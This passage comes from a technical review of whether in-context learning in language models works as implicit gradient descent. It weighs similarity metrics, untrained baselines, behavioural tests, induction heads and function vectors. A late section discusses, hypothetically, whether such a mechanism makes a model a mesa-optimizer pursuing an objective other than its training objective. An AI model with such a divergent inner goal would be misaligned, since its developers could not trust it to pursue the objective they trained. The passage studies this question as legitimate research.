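which is near zero for small changes and approaches one half for very large ones. Two unrelated changes about 1.24 times as long as $z$ would score 0.186, the average that Dai and colleagues reported for the smaller model. Their random baseline would not have revealed the problem if, as they describe it, they generated the random change directly, because it would then not contain $-z$.

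This calculation shows only what the measure can do. To find out what happened in the experiment, Deutch and colleagues computed the score with and without rescaling. It was 0.187 with rescaling, almost exactly the original result, and 0.102 without it, a loss of nearly half the reported similarity.

SimAM has a different flaw, because it compares whole attention maps instead of the changes to them. A model that moves further from its starting point can get a lower score even if it moves in the right direction, and the learning rate partly determines how far it moves. Deutch and colleagues therefore also used SimAM$_\Delta$, which compares the changes in the attention scores. Its average for ordinary fine-tuning was 0.267.

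### The untrained baseline

A model with random weights is a better control than random vectors. It has not learned to learn from a prompt, so any similarity it shows can't come from a learned algorithm. Deutch and colleagues used two such models, one entirely untrained and one that kept only the trained model's embeddings and normalisation layers. The table gives the results on five datasets, excluding AG News. The average rows are simple means.

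| Dataset | Trained | Only embeddings and normalisation trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Changes in attention outputs (SimAOU)* | | | |
| SST-2 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| SST-5 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| *Changes in attention maps (SimAM*$_\Delta$*)* | | | |
| SST-2 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
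| SST-5 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| MR | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| CB | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Average | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

For attention outputs, the untrained model matched or beat the trained one on four of the five datasets. Some of the differences are within the variation between runs, but the trained model shows no general advantage. So the similarity does not depend on having learned to use demonstrations. Processing a text and training on it may both leave traces of the same words, even in a random network.

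The results for attention maps are less clear. The trained model scored higher than the untrained model on SST-2, SST-5 and Subj, with a large difference on SST-5, but slightly lower on MR and about the same on CB. Pretraining may therefore bring the two kinds of attention change closer together on some tasks, though the measure cannot show whether gradient descent is the reason.

The untrained result seems to remove the main evidence for the strong correspondence, because a measure that gives the same score to models with and without in-context learning can't show how in-context learning works. Deutch and colleagues call the result strong evidence against the correspondence, which seems to overstate it. The low scores do count against a close match in every layer, but as Deutch and colleagues acknowledge, gradient descent might still take place in only some layers, and averages over all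 the layers could hide it.

### Layer causality

Deutch and colleagues also point to a structural difference, which they call layer causality, between in-context learning and fine-tuning. In a forward pass, each layer's output can depend only on the layers before it. When the query reaches layer 5, it can use what layers 1 to 4 have computed from the demonstrations, but the later layers have not run yet. In fine-tuning, back-propagation runs from the last layer to the first, so the update to layer 5 also depends on every later layer.

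A network with two weights shows why this matters. Suppose it predicts $w_2w_1x$, with $x=1$, $w_1=1$ and a target of $y=5$. The gradient of half the squared error with respect to the first weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1}=(w_2w_1x-y)\,w_2x .$$

If $w_2=3$, the gradient is $-6$, and gradient descent increases $w_1$. If $w_2=-3$, the gradient is $24$, and gradient descent decreases $w_1$. Finding which way to change the first layer therefore requires information about the second.

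Regression transformers like those of von Oswald and colleagues avoid this difficulty. The linear model they train in the forward pass has only one layer of weights, and they can compute its error directly from the demonstrations. Fine-tuning a deep transformer within its own forward pass is much harder.

A transformer could in principle train another network. Deutch and colleagues mention a construction by Panigrahi and colleagues in which a transformer's forward pass carries out back-propagation for a smaller transformer. The larger model has enough layers to simulate the smaller one's forward pass and then its backward pass. Deutch and colleagues know of no sign that real models do this. It would also differ from the strong correspondence, because the model would be training a smaller network instead of itself.

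### Gradient descent one layer at a time

To test whether layer causality matters, Deutch and colleagues changed fine-tuning so that each layer learns without information from later ones. They call the method layer-causal gradient descent, or LCGD. It works as follows:

1. Take the output $\hat h_i^{\ell}$ of attention layer $\ell$ at token $i$.
2. Convert it directly into a prediction of the next token, using the final normalisation and output matrix of the language model. These stay frozen.
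3. Compare this prediction with the actual next token $e_{i+1}$, and update only layer $\ell$ to reduce the error.

The total loss over $L$ layers is

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\mathrm{CE}\big(U(\hat h_i^{\ell}),\,e_{i+1}\big),$$

where $U$ is the conversion in step 2 and $\mathrm{CE}$ is cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting tokens. The program treats the inputs to each layer as constants, so no gradient passes from one layer to another. The method relies on earlier findings that a language model's intermediate layers often already contain a reasonable prediction of the next token.

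LCGD resembled in-context learning more than ordinary fine-tuning did. Averaged over six datasets, the similarity of attention-output changes rose from 0.102 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.167 with LCGD, and the similarity of attention-map changes rose from 0.267 to 0.336. AG News was the exception, with its output score falling from 0.18 to 0.13 and its map score from 0.50 to 0.43. The original SimAM also fell on average, from 0.435 to 0.283. SimAM penalises large changes, so this drop may only reflect LCGD's larger gradients.

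On attention-map changes, trained models using LCGD also scored higher than untrained models using ordinary gradient descent on all five datasets tested in both cases. The two cases differ in both training and method, so applying LCGD to an untrained model would show how much of the advantage comes from the method alone.

Deutch and colleagues could not rule out other explanations for the improvement. They used the same hyperparameters for both methods, but LCGD's larger gradients could have changed the layers more strongly, with effects that built up through the network. The gains were also uneven, with ordinary gradient descent doing substantially better than LCGD on attention-map changes in layers 12 to 17.

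The two methods also made quite different changes, with a cosine similarity of around 0.1 to 0.2 on most datasets. LCGD is therefore not just an approximation of ordinary fine-tuning that removes its unrealistic parts. Deutch and colleagues call the scores still low and the results mixed. They suggest that the choice of hyperparameters could be responsible, but think the strong correspondence more likely has deeper problems, even in its layer-causal form.

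### Evidence from newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have rerun these similarity measures on newer language models. In the closest study, *IA2*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025) compared attention outputs in Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They recorded the outputs for 100 test queries per dataset with demonstrations in the prompt. Then they fine-tuned each model on the same demonstrations and recorded the outputs without them in the prompt.

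The two sets of outputs were poorly aligned. They were more similar in the first and last layers and least similar in the middle, where one would expect the model to combine information from the demonstrations. Mishra and colleagues compared whole outputs rather than changes in outputs. Because the two models share nearly all their weights, their whole outputs should be more alike whatever the models have learned, which makes the poor alignment stronger evidence against the strong correspondence.

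But their fine-tuning differed from that of Dai and colleagues. They trained until the loss stopped improving, and they changed the query, key and output matrices by adding small matrices to them, leaving the value matrices unchanged. The result shows that models fine-tuned until the loss stops improving work differently inside, but it doesn't directly test a single pass over the demonstrations.

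*The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models* (2024) reports a similar difference on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The two methods could reach the same accuracy, but fine-tuning grouped the model's representations of questions more sharply by answer in the second half of the network. Equal accuracy therefore does not show that the two methods work the same way.

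Mishra and colleagues also looked for a weight change that does reproduce in-context learning. They trained a model to copy, without demonstrations, the attention outputs it had produced with them. On SST-2 with four examples, this gave Qwen3-4B an accuracy of 82.7%, close to the 85.4% it reached with demonstrations and well above the 65.2% from ordinary fine-tuning. The same weight change applied to all queries, unlike the exact updates of the MLP theorem. The method did much worse than in-context learning on science questions with free-form answers, scoring 6.9% compared with 37.5%.

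The weight changes from copying and from ordinary fine-tuning had almost no directions in common. This suggests that a weight update can imitate in-context learning, but that gradient descent on the labels produces a different update. Comparing two separate fine-tuning runs would strengthen the evidence. Each change covers only eight directions in a very large space, so even two runs of the same method might overlap little.

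*Learning without training* found that implicit updates agree with fine-tuning in a small regression transformer. This agreement does not seem to carry over to pretrained language models, although nobody has made exactly the same comparison on both kinds of model.

In *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*, He and Hu (2026) trained a model to change its attention more when its demonstrations changed. Its attention became much more sensitive, but its accuracy still barely depended on whether the demonstrations matched the task. The added attention went to formatting and the text of the demonstrations rather than to their labels. Similar attention maps therefore need not mean similar learning, so a comparison of in-context learning with fine-tuning should also test how the labels affect the answers.

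The other problem is the length of the prompt. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, Ovcharov (2026) measured how far a model's hidden state moved between a zero-shot prompt and one with demonstrations. Random text of the same length as the demonstrations also moved it. In 12 open models, this shift was between 11% and 79% as large as the shift from real demonstrations.

SimAOU has the same weakness, since it subtracts a short prompt's activations from a long prompt's. A fine-tuned model gets only the short prompt, so it has no such length effect. Some of the difference between the two methods may therefore come from prompt length rather than learning, and the corrected scores may be too low. To measure the effect of the demonstrations, a new comparison could replace the zero-shot prompt with random text of equal length. It could also run the same test on an untrained model.

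## Behavioural tests and rival explanations in pretrained models

Researchers can also test the gradient-descent hypothesis by comparing the answers of fine-tuned and prompted models instead of their activations. If in-context learning is gradient descent, the two models should give the same answers, and reordering or relabelling the demonstrations should change those answers in the same way.

### What weights can do and what pretrained models do

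Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, separate two claims. The first is that, for a given task, some set of transformer weights makes in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The second is that the weights produced by ordinary pretraining do so for any well-defined task. The constructions of von Oswald and colleagues and of Akyürek and colleagues support only the first claim, and the regression experiments used models trained specifically to learn in context. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the second claim may be too strong, so evidence against it does not rule out that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent on some tasks.

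They compared the matrices that von Oswald and colleagues constructed with those of LLaMA-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model. They assumed that an input and its label would each take up 4,096 numbers, the size of LLaMA-7B's embeddings. The constructed key and query matrices would then have 4,096 ones among 67 million entries and zeros everywhere else. About 75% of the value matrix would also be zero. The matrices of LLaMA-7B and GPT-J have far fewer entries near zero.

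This counts against the exact matrices in the construction, but not against equivalent ones, because the number of zeros depends on the choice of coordinates. For example, rotating all the token vectors by 45 degrees turns

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{into}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second matrix has no zeros, but it gives the same attention scores for the rotated tokens as the first gives for the original ones. Rank, which is 1 for both matrices, would be a better property to compare.

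Shen and colleagues also examined GPT-J at several points between 310,000 and 380,000 training steps. Its weights kept changing while its few-shot accuracy stayed about the same. They argue that a model relying on one special set of weights would not behave this way. However, many sets of weights can compute the same function, so a gradient-descent circuit could survive these changes.

### Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on the same demonstrations

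The main experiment compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on AG News, SST-2, CB and RTE. The last two test whether one sentence follows from another. The experiment used one, two, four or eight demonstrations and four learning rates, and the fine-tuning loss covered only the labels. An answer counted as correct only if the right label was the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, so a model could score worse than random guessing among the labels.

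In-context learning was usually more accurate and improved faster as the number of demonstrations grew. Fine-tuning needed many more examples:

| Dataset | Fine-tuned on 8 examples | Fine-tuned on 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 42% | 69% |
| CB | 39% | 72% |
| SST-2 | 49% | 75% |
| RTE | 36% | 65% |

With a single demonstration, at least one fine-tuning setting nearly matched in-context learning for each dataset. But the best setting differed between datasets, and even with that setting, the fine-tuned model's output probabilities differed from the prompted model's.

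Shen and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities produced by in-context learning and fine-tuning by counting how many of the ten most probable tokens the two methods shared. As a baseline, they measured the same overlap between two prompts with the same demonstrations in different orders. The two methods consistently shared fewer tokens than the two prompts did.

The low overlap shows that none of the tested settings reproduced in-context learning. But on AG News, models fine-tuned with different learning rates or for different lengths of time also shared few tokens with each other, so low overlap is weak evidence against the idea that in-context learning matches gradient descent with some other setting.

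Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned for 200 epochs, or passes through the demonstrations, which means at least 200 gradient steps. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers, so a forward pass could take only 32 steps if each layer took one. Dai and colleagues had compared in-context learning with fine-tuning for one epoch. Shen and colleagues' experiment tests a different claim, that in-context learning gives the same result as fine-tuning to convergence.

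To represent a small learner hidden inside the model, they also fine-tuned only the value matrix of one layer, either in the middle or near the end of the network, and found similar gaps. However, the learner that von Oswald and colleagues describe is a regression model whose weights change only in the activations. Training a stored matrix to predict label words is a different procedure, so a poor match is weak evidence against such a learner.

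### The order of the demonstrations

Shen and colleagues also argue from the order of the demonstrations. Let $f(D,x)$ be the prompted model's answer and $g(\theta_D,x)$ the answer after training on $D$. If the two are equal for every prompt, they must also change by the same amount when the order changes from $A$ to $B$:

$$f(D_A,x)-f(D_B,x)=g(\theta_{D_A},x)-g(\theta_{D_B},x).$$

Full-batch gradient descent averages the gradient over all the demonstrations before each step, so their order doesn't affect the result. Language models do respond to the order of their demonstrations, so in-context learning can't be exactly equivalent to full-batch gradient descent.

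The argument doesn't apply to gradient descent that uses one example at a time. In the earlier worked example, suppose the learner starts from zero weights and takes a step of size 0.5 on each demonstration in turn. If it starts with the first demonstration, its weights become $(1,0)$ and then $(2,1)$, and it predicts 4. In the opposite order, they become $(1.5,1.5)$ and then $(1.75,1.5)$, and it predicts 4.75. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned their models one demonstration at a time, in prompt order, so the theorem doesn't rule out the equivalence they proposed.

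A causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, makes even a network built for full-batch gradient descent sensitive to the order of its demonstrations. GPT and LLaMA models have such a mask. When the network updates the label of the first demonstration in the prompt, it can't use the second. The table shows the effect on the two-layer construction of von Oswald and colleagues, starting from zero weights.

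| Procedure | Answer with demonstration 1 first | Answer with demonstration 2 first |
|---|---|---|
| One full-batch gradient step | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| One pass, one example at a time | 4 | 4.75 |
| Two constructed layers, no mask | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Two constructed layers, causal mask | 4.5 | 5.25 |

Sensitivity to order therefore rules out exact full-batch gradient descent but not an imperfect version of it inside a causal transformer.

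Whether gradient descent on one example at a time can explain in-context learning depends on the size of the order effects. Shen and colleagues measured these in LLaMA-7B on AG News, using ten random orders of eight demonstrations. They calculated how much each token's probability varied between orders and summed this over the vocabulary. In-context learning was much more sensitive to order than stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses one or a few examples per step, or Adam, a variant that adapts its step sizes. The pattern was similar for Qwen-7B and GPT-J.

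But long training reduces the effect of order, as Shen and colleagues also observed. In the worked example, the answers for the two orders differ by 0.75 after one pass and by 0.56 after two. Each further pass shrinks the gap by a quarter, and after 200 passes both orders give 4. Shen and colleagues measured order sensitivity every 20 epochs, so they did not measure it after a single pass, when we expect the largest effect. Their results are good evidence that in-context learning differs from long fine-tuning with SGD or Adam, but weaker evidence that it differs from a single pass.

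### Training a gradient step to imitate a prompt

Zhang and colleagues approached the question from the other direction by meta-training a model so that one gradient step can replace a passage in its prompt. The method doesn't need correct answers as targets, because the prompted model's own predictions worked almost as well.

Adding a rank-one matrix to the original weight matrices, a very small change, gave 59.4% accuracy after the step on SQuAD, a set of questions about passages. This was about as good as changing all the weights freely. The model also used the content of the passage, since a step on an irrelevant passage lowered its accuracy to 29.7%.

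However, this ability depended on the training data. A model meta-trained to continue Wikipedia text scored 47.8% on SQuAD after further training on the question format, barely better than ordinary fine-tuning. A model meta-trained on single passages also did worse when given several at once, with accuracy falling from 57.2% with one passage to 46.3% with four and 39.6% with 16. Training with four passages at a time raised accuracy to 51.5% with four passages and 45.6% with 16.

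A gradient step can therefore be trained to reproduce some of a prompt's effects. This is the converse of the gradient-descent hypothesis, so it doesn't show that a prompt acts as a gradient step.

### Generalisation and interference

Differences in how in-context learning and fine-tuning generalise are also informative. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* reports an experiment in which Gemini 1.5 Flash was fine-tuned on statements that named a fictional celebrity and then gave a description. When given the description, the fine-tuned model almost never picked the right name. When the whole dataset was placed in the prompt instead, the model was almost always right.

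If the forward pass fine-tuned the model on its prompt, in-context learning should have the same trouble with reversed statements as fine-tuning. A simpler explanation for why it does better is that attention can look up a statement in the prompt from either the name or the description. The contrast between in-context learning and fine-tuning was weaker in other tests. Fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals when the facts were part of a larger body of related knowledge, and in-context learning barely helped with categories about which the model had seen only one fact.

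In the same study, researchers also made fine-tuning generalise better by changing its data. They asked a model to draw inferences from the training texts in its prompt and added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then often matched or outperformed in-context learning. Part of the difference between the two methods therefore comes from what the model works out before it answers, rather than from any fixed limit on what its weights can store.

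*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* criticises many earlier comparisons for giving the two methods unequal resources, such as different numbers of examples or too little fine-tuning. Its experiments gave 18 open models the same strings from artificial languages and tested whether they assigned higher probability to grammatical strings than to ungrammatical ones. Fine-tuning worked well for all the models, while in-context learning varied widely. In-context learning also depended on which tokens made up the language, even when the grammar stayed the same. A learner that used only the pattern in the examples would do equally well with any symbols, so prior associations with the tokens probably affect what models learn from a prompt.

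Another difference might appear when the task changes partway through a prompt. Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, trained small transformers on linear and quadratic functions and tested them on prompts that switched from one to the other. More examples before the switch generally increased the error, while more examples after it reduced the error, with diminishing returns. Models trained on linear functions first and quadratic functions second recovered fastest when the prompt switched to quadratic functions. Those trained on the two kinds in random order recovered least.

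Different algorithms could produce this kind of interference. A least-squares fit to the whole prompt would also mix the two functions, and a model choosing between known tasks would need enough new evidence to change its choice. Rød and colleagues suggest comparing the models with standard regression methods, which could help separate these possibilities. They did not test pretrained models, but they cite an experiment by Coleman and colleagues in which Vicuna-13B answered every question correctly when each story had its own prompt, but only about 75% when the prompt contained eight stories.

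### Recognising a familiar task

A model may use demonstrations to recognise a task it has already learned. The film-review prompt, for example, might only indicate that the task is to judge sentiment and answer "positive" or "negative". If so, a prompt can help even when some of its labels are wrong.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in the demonstrations with random ones. They tested six language models, including GPT-3, on up to 26 datasets, with two ways of choosing an answer. With 16 demonstrations, random labels mostly lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

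Other features of the demonstrations often mattered more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated text lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. When the models predicted labels directly, replacing the set of labels with random English words lowered performance by 5 to 16 points. The demonstrations thus seem to have helped largely by showing what kind of text to expect and which answers were possible.

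Random labels should hurt gradient descent on the labels more than they hurt in-context learning. In a two-way task with labels of +1 and −1, the sum $\sum_i y_ix_i$ averages to zero over random labels, so the update carries no consistent information about the task. Fine-tuning on every token of the demonstrations, as Dai and colleagues did, could still teach the model the format and the possible answers. The random-label result is therefore stronger evidence against learning the input-label mapping by gradient descent than against fine-tuning in general.

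Labels do have some effect, although later researchers often summarise the result as showing that they don't matter. Min and colleagues themselves found that GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification when all the labels were wrong. They also note that some models were barely better than guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, which left little room for a drop. Wrong labels can do much more damage when the labels have no familiar meaning, as in the DETAIL experiments with arbitrary letters.

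Task recognition and learning from labels can both contribute to in-context learning, so testing for gradient descent on familiar tasks alone could miss a learning process that the model uses only on unfamiliar ones.

### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a text contains the name "Nora Quill" and later "Nora" again, the head attends to the token after the first "Nora" and raises the probability of "Quill". This takes at least two attention layers. A head in an earlier layer gives each token information about the one before it, and the induction head uses that information to find the token that followed the first "Nora".

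*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that induction heads are a main source of in-context learning. It measured this learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Ablating (disabling) induction heads reduced this measure in small models, while ablating most other heads seemed to increase it.

The paper explains that some tokens can be predicted both from ordinary knowledge of language and from patterns earlier in the text. When damage makes the model worse at predicting these tokens from ordinary knowledge, context can improve the prediction more, so its measured benefit grows. The increase therefore does not mean that the damaged model learns better, and the measure need not follow a model's accuracy on a task with demonstrations.

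Copying alone would not solve the film-review task, because the same colon comes before every label. A strict induction head at the final colon would attend equally to all the labels and favour the most common one, regardless of the new review's content. To answer correctly, the model must also match the content of the reviews, or work out the task in some other way.

Induction heads may be compatible with gradient descent. The regression models of von Oswald and colleagues also used one layer to join each label to its input and another to combine the demonstrations. Finding this two-layer structure in a language model would not show whether the second layer copies, averages or takes a gradient step.

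### Function vectors

A function vector is a compact representation of a task that researchers can extract from a model's attention heads. Adding it to the model's hidden state can make the model perform the task without useful demonstrations. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the heads that carry these vectors with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

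To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the labels in a prompt, then replaced one head's output with its average output on correctly labelled prompts for the same task. The head received a high function-vector score if this raised the probability of the right answer. To score induction heads, they repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens and measured how much each head attended to the token that should come next.

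The top 2% of heads on the two scores did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by only 5–15% in the others. However, function-vector heads also tended to have high induction scores, typically around the 90th to 95th percentile. Disabling heads of one kind could therefore also disable heads of the other kind. To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt disabled the top heads of one kind while preserving the top 2% of the other.

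In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads in this way reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads reduced it substantially more, and the difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, disabling either kind had similar effects. On the older measure, which compares the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, though this difference shrank with model size. The choice of measure therefore explains much of the conflict with the earlier result.

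The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their effect on few-shot answers but induction heads for their attention to random tokens. Using separate tasks to select and test the heads avoids overfitting to particular tasks, but it doesn't remove this advantage. The results still show that models above a billion parameters can solve these tasks without most of their strongest induction heads.

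Training history suggests a connection between induction heads and function-vector heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads started with high induction scores and later became function-vector heads, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism.

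They also added function vectors to prompts with shuffled labels. On average across 40 tasks, this restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffling in nearly every model. Correct labels mattered on these tasks, which further qualifies Min and colleagues' random-label result. The recovery also shows that an average vector for the task can largely replace the information in a particular set of labels.

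That fits task recognition well, but it doesn't exclude gradient descent. A regression learner would also produce a compact description of the task, its fitted weights, and averaging those weights over many prompts for the same task could give a good solution too. A function vector shows what the model passes to later layers, but not how the model computed it from the demonstrations.

### What the rival accounts predict for a derivative probe

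Second derivatives could help separate these accounts. If the demonstrations affect the answer only through a task vector $t$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x\,\partial y_i}=\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x\,\partial t}\;\frac{\partial t}{\partial y_i}.$$

When $t$ only selects among $M$ known linear tasks, the mixed derivatives across all labels together span at most $M-1$ directions. For a single gradient step, the number of directions can grow with the number of demonstrations.

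| Account | If all the labels become random | Mixed derivatives between query and labels |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step on the labels | The model loses the input-label mapping | Each points along its demonstration's input |
| Recognising a known task | Little changes if the inputs and format identify the task | Few directions, and near zero once one task is almost certain |
| Strict induction at a shared colon | The answer follows the most common label | Zero, because the query's content does not affect the copying |
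| Function vectors | Depends on how the model computes the vector | All act through $t$; few directions if $t$ selects among a few tasks |

These predictions follow from simplified versions of each account, and nobody appears to have tested them on a pretrained model. Real models may also combine several mechanisms. A researcher could start by comparing familiar labels with arbitrary letters on the same inputs. If the model mainly recognises the task when the labels are familiar, its mixed derivatives should be small with those labels and larger with the letters.

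### Would gradient descent make the model an inner optimizer?

Some of the interest in the gradient-descent hypothesis comes from AI safety. Hubinger and colleagues, who introduced the term mesa-optimizer, define an optimizer as a system that searches internally for options that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. They worry that an optimizer that arises inside a trained model might pursue a different objective from the one developers trained the model on.

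If a language model performs gradient descent in its forward pass, that would seem to show that ordinary training can produce an inner optimizer without anyone intending it. Developers train the model to predict text, but it would be using a procedure it learned during training to reduce another loss, on the examples in its prompt.

However, the regression construction may not meet the definition. Its layer has the gradient of squared error built in, with no separate representation of the loss that one could replace with another, such as absolute error. A strict reading would exclude it because it applies one fixed update rule and does not search for whatever reduces a given objective, while a looser reading would count repeatedly reducing squared error as optimization even if the loss is built in. There may be no sharp boundary, since a network could also switch between several built-in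 losses depending on the prompt.

Evidence that a model performs gradient descent on its demonstrations would support the claim that inner optimizers can arise, but not the claim that the model has dangerous goals. A model can reduce its error on a few demonstrations without planning or having goals that extend beyond the prompt. The training program that produces a language model is also an optimizer, and it doesn't seek power.

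The Alignment Forum post *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* accepts the one-layer regression result but points out that the task differs from what GPT does. When a prompt gives the capitals of France, England and Spain and then asks for Germany's, the model has already learned in training that the answer is Berlin, so the examples only indicate which kind of answer to give. To explain this by gradient descent, one would have to specify what model the network trains on these examples and what loss it uses.

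The post is harsher about Dai and colleagues. Besides the earlier objections to the missing loss and the design of their fine-tuning, it suggests that any two changes that improve a model may resemble each other more than either resembles random noise. This would explain some of the reported similarity without a shared algorithm. Deutch and colleagues later raised a further problem when they found similarity in an untrained baseline, which had no learned ability.

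Von Oswald has accepted part of this criticism. Replying to a separate online summary of his team's paper, he agreed that their detailed account of the mechanism covers only transformers made of attention layers. He added that he tries to limit the claim to the simple problems they studied and was looking for ways to test the hypothesis in pretrained models. No commenter on the critical post is identifiable as an author of either paper.

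One commenter there suggested that language models might instead improve a prediction from layer to layer, since researchers can often read a rough next-token prediction from the middle of a network. The post's author replied that most layered networks compute increasingly useful features, so better predictions in later layers would not be enough to show this. A single decoder that worked at every layer would be stronger evidence, because it would suggest that the layers revise one shared prediction. In the results they discussed, decoders trained for one layer worked somewhat worse on others, especially distant ones.

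## Methods built on the meta-gradient view

If attention to demonstrations works like gradient descent, techniques that improve gradient descent might also improve prompting. Researchers have tried adding momentum, repeated steps and batches to the forward pass, and most report gains. But a gain supports the gradient-descent hypothesis only if simpler explanations do not also predict it, and the published experiments rarely include the comparison needed to determine whether they do.

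### Momentum attention

Gradient descent with momentum moves the weights by a decaying sum of past gradients instead of by the latest one alone. Dai and colleagues treat value vectors as attention meta-gradients, so they added a decaying sum of values to ordinary attention:

$$V\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{K^{\top}q_t}{\sqrt d}\right)+\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\eta^{\,t-i}v_i .$$

Here $t$ is the position of the current token and $\eta$ is a number between 0 and 1. They expected faster training and better performance.

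They trained two 350-million-parameter GPT models from scratch, one with the momentum term and one without. On texts of 1,024 tokens, momentum reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 15.14 to 15.02. Average accuracy on six few-shot datasets rose from 51.9% to 54.7%. The gains ranged from 0.3 points on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physics, to 6.3 points on IMDB film reviews.

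The formula resembles momentum only loosely. In the dual form, each update is a value multiplied by a key, but the extra term has no keys, so it doesn't depend on the current query vector. The extra term also gives older values less weight, whereas with real momentum an old gradient keeps contributing to later steps, so its total effect grows with age. For $\eta=0.5$, the last three gradients have total weights of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, from newest to oldest, while momentum attention gives the last three values weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.

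A preference for recent tokens could explain the gain without any gradient descent. Dai and colleagues note that the term strengthens this preference, and they cite earlier evidence that such a preference helps language models. The experiment lacks a control model with a different recency bias, such as a penalty on attention scores that grows with distance. It would also take several training runs of each model to find out how much of a 2.8-point difference is due to chance.

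### Repeating the forward pass

Training usually takes many steps, so if one forward pass is like one step, further passes over the demonstrations should help. Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Forward Tuning Boosts In-context Learning in Language Models*, tested this idea with the following procedure:

1. Run the demonstrations through the model without a query, and store the keys and values from every layer.
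2. Run them again, with each layer attending to both the stored and the fresh keys and values.
3. Move the stored keys $\tilde K$ towards the fresh keys $K_t$, and do the same for the values:

$$\tilde K_t=\tilde K_{t-1}+\eta M_t,\qquad M_t=(K_t-\tilde K_{t-1})+\beta M_{t-1}.$$

4. After up to 15 passes, give the model the query alone and let it attend to the stored keys and values.

The step size $\eta$ was 0.01 and the momentum $\beta$ was 0.9. The experiments covered ten datasets and four model families, ranging from 125 million to 20 billion parameters, and used one demonstration per class. Small models often gained a lot. On SST-2, OPT-125M rose from 55.7% to 72.0%, while OPT-13B rose only from 94.0% to 94.8%. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses the best continuation of a text, no model gained a full point.

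These figures are the best accuracy after any of the 15 passes, chosen separately for each model and dataset. This inflates the gains unless the choice was made using separate validation data. Accuracy fell after its peak, often sharply in the larger OPT models, so the number of passes also matters. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models overfit the demonstrations.

The update rule is a running average of keys and values, with no loss and no comparison between labels and predictions. Yang and colleagues found that the differences $K_t-\tilde K_{t-1}$, which they call pseudo-gradients, shrink from pass to pass, and they compare this with ordinary training. But a running average of any sequence that converges would show the same pattern.

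They also report that momentum improved results by 6.07% on average. However, momentum makes the stored keys move further in the same number of passes. If the fresh keys stayed constant, 15 passes would move the stored ones 14% of the way towards them without momentum and 65% with it. Half of the 24 runs without momentum reached their best accuracy on pass 14 or 15, compared with two of the 24 with it, which suggests that many of the runs without momentum may have stopped too early. A fair comparison would give those runs a larger step size.

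Extra computation is a plausible explanation for the main result. On the second pass, the first demonstration can attend to the stored keys and values of later ones, which the causal mask prevents in an ordinary prompt. The first control should be an ordinary prompt with the demonstrations written twice, since this would give a similar benefit. A second control would use random labels. Repeated gradient steps should then fit the wrong labels increasingly closely and reduce accuracy, whereas passes that only clarify the format could still help.

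### Processing demonstrations as a batch

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2024) use the theory in *Batch-ICL* to explain why the order of demonstrations matters. They compare an ordinary prompt to training on one example at a time, and expect processing the demonstrations as a batch to remove the order effects and some of the noise.

The method puts each demonstration in its own prompt, followed by the query, and runs each prompt through the model. At a chosen layer, it averages the last token's hidden states across the prompts. It then runs the query without demonstrations, inserts the average at that layer and lets the remaining layers produce the answer. The order of the demonstrations cannot affect the answer because averaging ignores order.

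The worked example shows why this matches a batch gradient step. A step of size 1 on the first demonstration alone gives weights $(2,0)$ and the answer 2. A step on the second alone gives $(3,3)$ and the answer 9. The average answer is 5.5, the same as for one step on both demonstrations together. But averaging the weights gives the same answer as averaging the predictions here, so a linear model cannot be used to distinguish batch gradient descent from averaging predictions.

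The main experiments used Llama 2 with four demonstrations and averaged results over ten runs with different demonstrations. QNLI, like RTE, tests relations between sentences, and MRPC tests whether a model can recognize paraphrases.

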